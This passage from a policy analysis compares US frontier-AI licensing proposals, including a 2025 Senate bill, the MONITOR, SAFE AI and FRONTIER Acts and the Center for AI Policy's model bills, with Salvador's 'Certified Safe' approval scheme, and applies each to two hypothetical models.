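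Under the 2025 bill, once A's developer takes steps to start the training run, it must take part in the programme and supply what the Secretary requests, but it does not need permission to train. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the company's engineers could use A for as long as they liked before the tests were finished. Selling access through the API counts as deployment, but the company could do so legally if it had cooperated, whatever the tests had found.

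The 2025 bill does not cover B. The Secretary may propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution and that resolution becomes law. By then, B would probably have been on sale for months, whereas Salvador's regulator could decide to include it without Congress. The senators seem to have seen the problem, since the plan for permanent oversight must address improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

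### Federal control of releases in 2026, and the new bills

In 2026 the Trump administration began to hold back models without any licensing statute. The president issued an executive order a few days before 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Salvador's reasoning supports Lawfare's description of this as de facto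 licensing. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is effectively an approval regulator, because it can in practice decide what reaches the market. But a company in his scheme would know its Certification Basis before the final tests, whereas the administration has published no list of the abilities that would lead it to block a model, no tests and no passing scores. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

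By then others were calling for a formal veto. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argued for mandatory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

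Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would create a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the regime, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Schiff's September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them.

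Of the senators' proposals, the MONITOR Act comes closest to Salvador's approval before use. Unlike the 2025 bill, it lets the government refuse approval. But it leaves the testing to outside organisations, whereas Salvador's regulator would do some of it itself. How well this works will depend largely on who chooses and pays those organisations. The FAA, Salvador's template, offers a warning, since it relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

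Two House proposals compete with Schiff's. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further than the MONITOR Act in ways that resemble Salvador's proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The government could also make a company state how fast its models' abilities may grow and keep to that limit. This resembles Salvador's checkpoint forecasts, though his apply to a single training run. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three. The July version, summarised in her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent audit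 every year. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, though like the other two it would let the government block dangerous models.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Salvador thought approval regulation could hardly work state by state. A federal licence alongside state rules would be a different arrangement, but a developer might have to satisfy both, which would add to the delay he lists among his deep problems.

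The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, longer than the gap between Model A and Model B.

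## The Center for AI Policy's model bills (2024 and 2025)

The senators' 2023 framework left the text of a law to be drafted later. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington nonprofit that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, drafted a bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. CAIP announced it in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 9 April 2024, four months before "Certified Safe" appeared. Model legislation is a complete text that any member of Congress may introduce, whole or in part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024), and his reading is useful for checking what its supporters and opponents said about it.

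### Four tiers and four permits

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay many of its staff 150% of the normal base rate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These restrictions respond to the worry about regulatory capture that Anderljung and colleagues raised, but they also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

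The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those with a final training run below 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 that do not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | Those with an ability that could pose major security risks, or with abilities at or very near the frontier | Permits |
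| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would write deployment rules within 30 months |

The lowest threshold is a hundredth of Salvador's. At his figure of $150 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^24 cost about $1.5 million in 2024, which many start-ups could afford. Mowshowitz thought this threshold too low. However, the duties at that level are fairly light, and a system moves up to high concern based on its capabilities, regardless of its compute. For the top tier, the agency would consider factors such as mathematical proof that the system is aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend). Mowshowitz expects almost no system to meet such tests, so the tier would work as a ban.

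A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit is narrow. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a deployment permit covers one final version of a model for a particular set of users. A company that substantially changes the model or its user base has to apply again, whereas Salvador would let a developer fine-tune a deployed model after notifying the regulator. The bill also requires a new training permit for any added "features" but doesn't make clear what counts as a feature, so under a strict reading even trivial changes to a product might need a permit. Systems that already existed would be exempt.

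Some applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objects that these categories are defined by purpose, while the danger depends on the underlying model's abilities. Someone who fine-tunes a powerful general model to recommend films still has a powerful general model. Salvador's proposal has no equivalent fast track, and one is less necessary because his compute threshold already excludes most specialised systems.

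### How the agency would decide

Three judges, chosen at random from a pool that the administrator appoints, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They would score it against criteria that the agency updates at least once a year. They could ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a limit on compute or compulsory insurance. The bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the staff to meet the deadline, while Salvador's Board has no deadline.

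For a training permit, the judges would look at the maximum abilities the company intends, its reasons for thinking them safe, its theory of how they will develop, and its plan for results that don't fit the theory, which might include halting the run and telling the government. This resembles Salvador's checkpoint capability estimates, but his have tolerance ranges and fixed consequences for results outside those ranges. Under the bill, a good forecast earns points, and a company with a poor one could perhaps make up for it elsewhere.

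The criteria for deployment include evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", a plan to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could copy itself, speed up AI research or help someone build a weapon. The same criteria apply to every high-concern system. The bill has no Certification Basis for the individual model and no agreed plan of tests, so an applicant would know the criteria but not necessarily the score it needed. The bill also does not require the agency to repeat a sample of the company's experiments.

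Mowshowitz repeatedly objects that a company could spend a fortune on a system without being able to predict whether the judges would let it be deployed. The judges would also weigh the applicant's resources and reputation, which he thinks could shut out newcomers or let an administration punish a company it dislikes. He admits a trade-off, because companies can get around purely technical rules, and a regulator that isn't allowed to consider whether a company is acting in good faith needs stricter rules for everyone. The precise requirements Salvador prefers would leave less room for favouritism, but until someone works out how to write them, his Board would also have to rely heavily on judgment.

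A company whose application was refused could appeal to a permanent board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Salvador proposes no appeals process. Mowshowitz thinks the bill is backwards in giving companies several chances at approval. Criminal courts give the accused several chances in order to protect the innocent, but he argues that the worst mistake in licensing is to approve a dangerous model. The bill partly addresses this, since, as Jules Robins points out in comments Mowshowitz quotes, a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

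### Chips, lawsuits and prison

The bill covers several matters that Salvador leaves to other laws or mentions only briefly, including a system for tracking high-performance AI chips. A chip registry would help expose secret training runs and replace some of the information that Salvador expected to get from the revoked executive order. It would help less if developers learned to train frontier models on ordinary computers spread across many places. Robins worries about this possibility, but Mowshowitz expects such training to remain inefficient for some time.

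The bill also goes further on lawsuits than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Developers would face strict liability, so they could owe damages even if they had taken reasonable care, with an exception for good-faith errors. When several companies shared responsibility, a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. Courts could add punitive damages, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had released the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Ruling out the second defense would cover dangers that nobody had thought to list in a Certification Basis. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle but suspects that this version goes too far.

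A person could go to prison for 10 to 25 years for training a model after the agency had refused a permit, lying in an application or defying an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without any permit would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz notes that this gives a company that expects a refusal a reason not to apply. Salvador's penalties are fines and the loss of the certificate, which may be too weak to deter a company willing to train in secret.

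The strongest powers are for emergencies. By Mowshowitz's account, the president could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work. Salvador's Board can stop a training run and his regulator can withdraw a certificate, but neither has power over the whole industry. Mowshowitz argues that a president facing a real emergency would find a way to stop an AI project anyway, so the law may as well provide for it. The administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 gives his argument some support.

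### The argument in *Reason*

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticized the bill as authoritarian in a Reason article, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, responded with a letter to the editor calling the article "deeply misleading". Each is right on some points.

Chilson and Green-Lowe disagree most sharply about emergencies. Chilson writes that the administrator alone could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months. Green-Lowe says the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Neither quotes the clause that sets the period, and the one-year limit in Mowshowitz's summary applies to emergencies the president declares. Both figures could come from the bill if an order may last six months but needs the president's approval within the first two, though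 Chilson would then be wrong that the administrator could act alone for the whole period. Even if Green-Lowe is right, an appointed official could shut down the industry for two months without the president's approval, which is a remarkable power for the head of a licensing agency.

Chilson also says the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe answers that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Neither statement fits the clauses Mowshowitz describes very well. Weather forecasting is on the fast-track list, so a developer whose weather model was large or capable enough to need a permit would still have to apply, using a form of less than two pages. Most weather models would presumably fall below 10^24 operations and face no requirements.

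Green-Lowe is less convincing on open models. Chilson says their developers would have to identify all their users and check that each has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe calls this false because open projects would pay no application fees and regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither fact shows that developers could ignore who their users are. The bill requires the judges to weigh the benefits of openness and forbids automatic refusals. But Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules here, thinks an open high-concern model would fail most of the deployment criteria because its developer cannot trace it, shut it down or prevent others from removing its safeguards.

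Chilson's complaint about democratic control is partly right. He says the bill tries to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down new regulations. The text that Mowshowitz quotes would let an urgent rule take effect without the usual wait, but Congress could still reject it. A clause that is harder to defend, and that Mowshowitz wants to delete, would let the agency reissue a rejected rule after changing one important threshold or penalty by 20%. Courts would also need "clear and convincing evidence" to weaken a rule that made the requirements stricter, but rules that relaxed them would get no such protection.

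Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected on constitutional grounds that the bill is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. Mowshowitz dismisses this as the sort of thing Cato always says, without answering the objection. If courts came to treat the release of a model as protected speech, Salvador's requirement of approval before deployment would have the same problem.

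### What changed in 2025

CAIP published a second version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025, which still required permits. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), independent auditors would first certify that a frontier system had enough safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) summarises this as "permitting based on independent private audits". Testing therefore became the basis for the permit, but the government still made the final decision.

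The bill does seem softer in other ways. CAIP's announcement mentions permits only for deployment. For data centres, it describes minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer identity checks instead of the 2024 bill's hardware permit. The bill exempts makers of narrow AI systems with limited uses and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. It keeps the liability rules and emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties harmed by an emergency order. CAIP admitted that the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025 but saw it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

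No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. The LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) quotes a Politico report that the first draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues later introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, CAIP called it the first federal bill for robust oversight of frontier AI, which it would probably not have done if anyone had already introduced CAIP's own bill.

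CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of money, after Green-Lowe warned donors that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. It kept a small reserve for reviewing legislation and estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month. In CAIP's farewell newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus lists the model bill separately from the bills that members of Congress had introduced.

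Similar ideas have since reached Congress, though CAIP's influence on them is unclear. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, the July 2026 FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers. If a verification organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

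### Was Salvador first?

Salvador claims that no earlier work had set out a detailed scheme for approving frontier AI, and he does not appear to cite CAIP's bill. CAIP presented the bill on a web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated 11 March 2024, five months before "Certified Safe" came out. The bill required approval before training and before deployment. It also specified who would decide, how soon, and how a company could appeal, and Salvador settles none of these as fully.

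The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) divided AI systems into tiers by hardware and capability, with separate requirements for training and deployment. Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, online by May 2024, presents a flow chart of regulation in which providers of computing power would block some customers and training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime. Both are much less detailed than Salvador's report, unlike CAIP's bill.

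A narrower claim would probably hold, since none of these earlier works follows a single model through certification as Salvador does, with requirements and tests written for that model. However, the bill was more complete as a law than his scheme, and he could have borrowed from its provisions on deadlines and appeals.

### Models A and B under the two bills

Model A, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has abilities at or near the frontier, so it is a high-concern system under the 2024 bill. Its developer needs permits for the hardware, the training run and the weights. It apparently also needs a deployment permit before its own engineers can use A, since the bill penalizes even using a frontier model without one. Selling access through the API would require another application because it would change the set of users. If the company had to apply for the first four permits one after another,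 and each took the full 60 days, it would wait 240 days, or about eight months. On Salvador's figures, the compute needed for a given ability halves in that time. The company could presumably file some of the applications together.

Model B, at 5 × 10^25 operations, is below Salvador's threshold but 50 times above the bill's. It is therefore classed as medium concern by the time training starts, and its developer has to register the plan and test B every month. B may no longer be near the frontier 16 months after A, but if A had an ability that could pose major security risks, B has it too and needs the same permits. The monthly tests give the agency a way to detect such an ability, which Salvador's flexible clauses lack. If B reaches 80% on a listed benchmark during training, the developer has to stop, and the chips may stand idle while the judges consider a permit, so a careful company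 would apply before it started. As ordinary models improve, more of them will reach 80%, and the agency would have to keep replacing the benchmarks or handle a growing number of applications.

The 2025 bill may cover neither model. At $150 million for 10^26 operations, A costs about $300 million to train and B at most $75 million, both far below the $1 billion exemption. The exemption applies to a developer's spending, so a large company with several such projects might still exceed the limit, while a newcomer that trained only A would not. A spending limit also becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both increase what a dollar buys. At Salvador's rates, the spending limit would have slipped four times as far as the compute threshold after four years. The bill does let the administrator revise its technical thresholds by regulation as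 algorithms improve.
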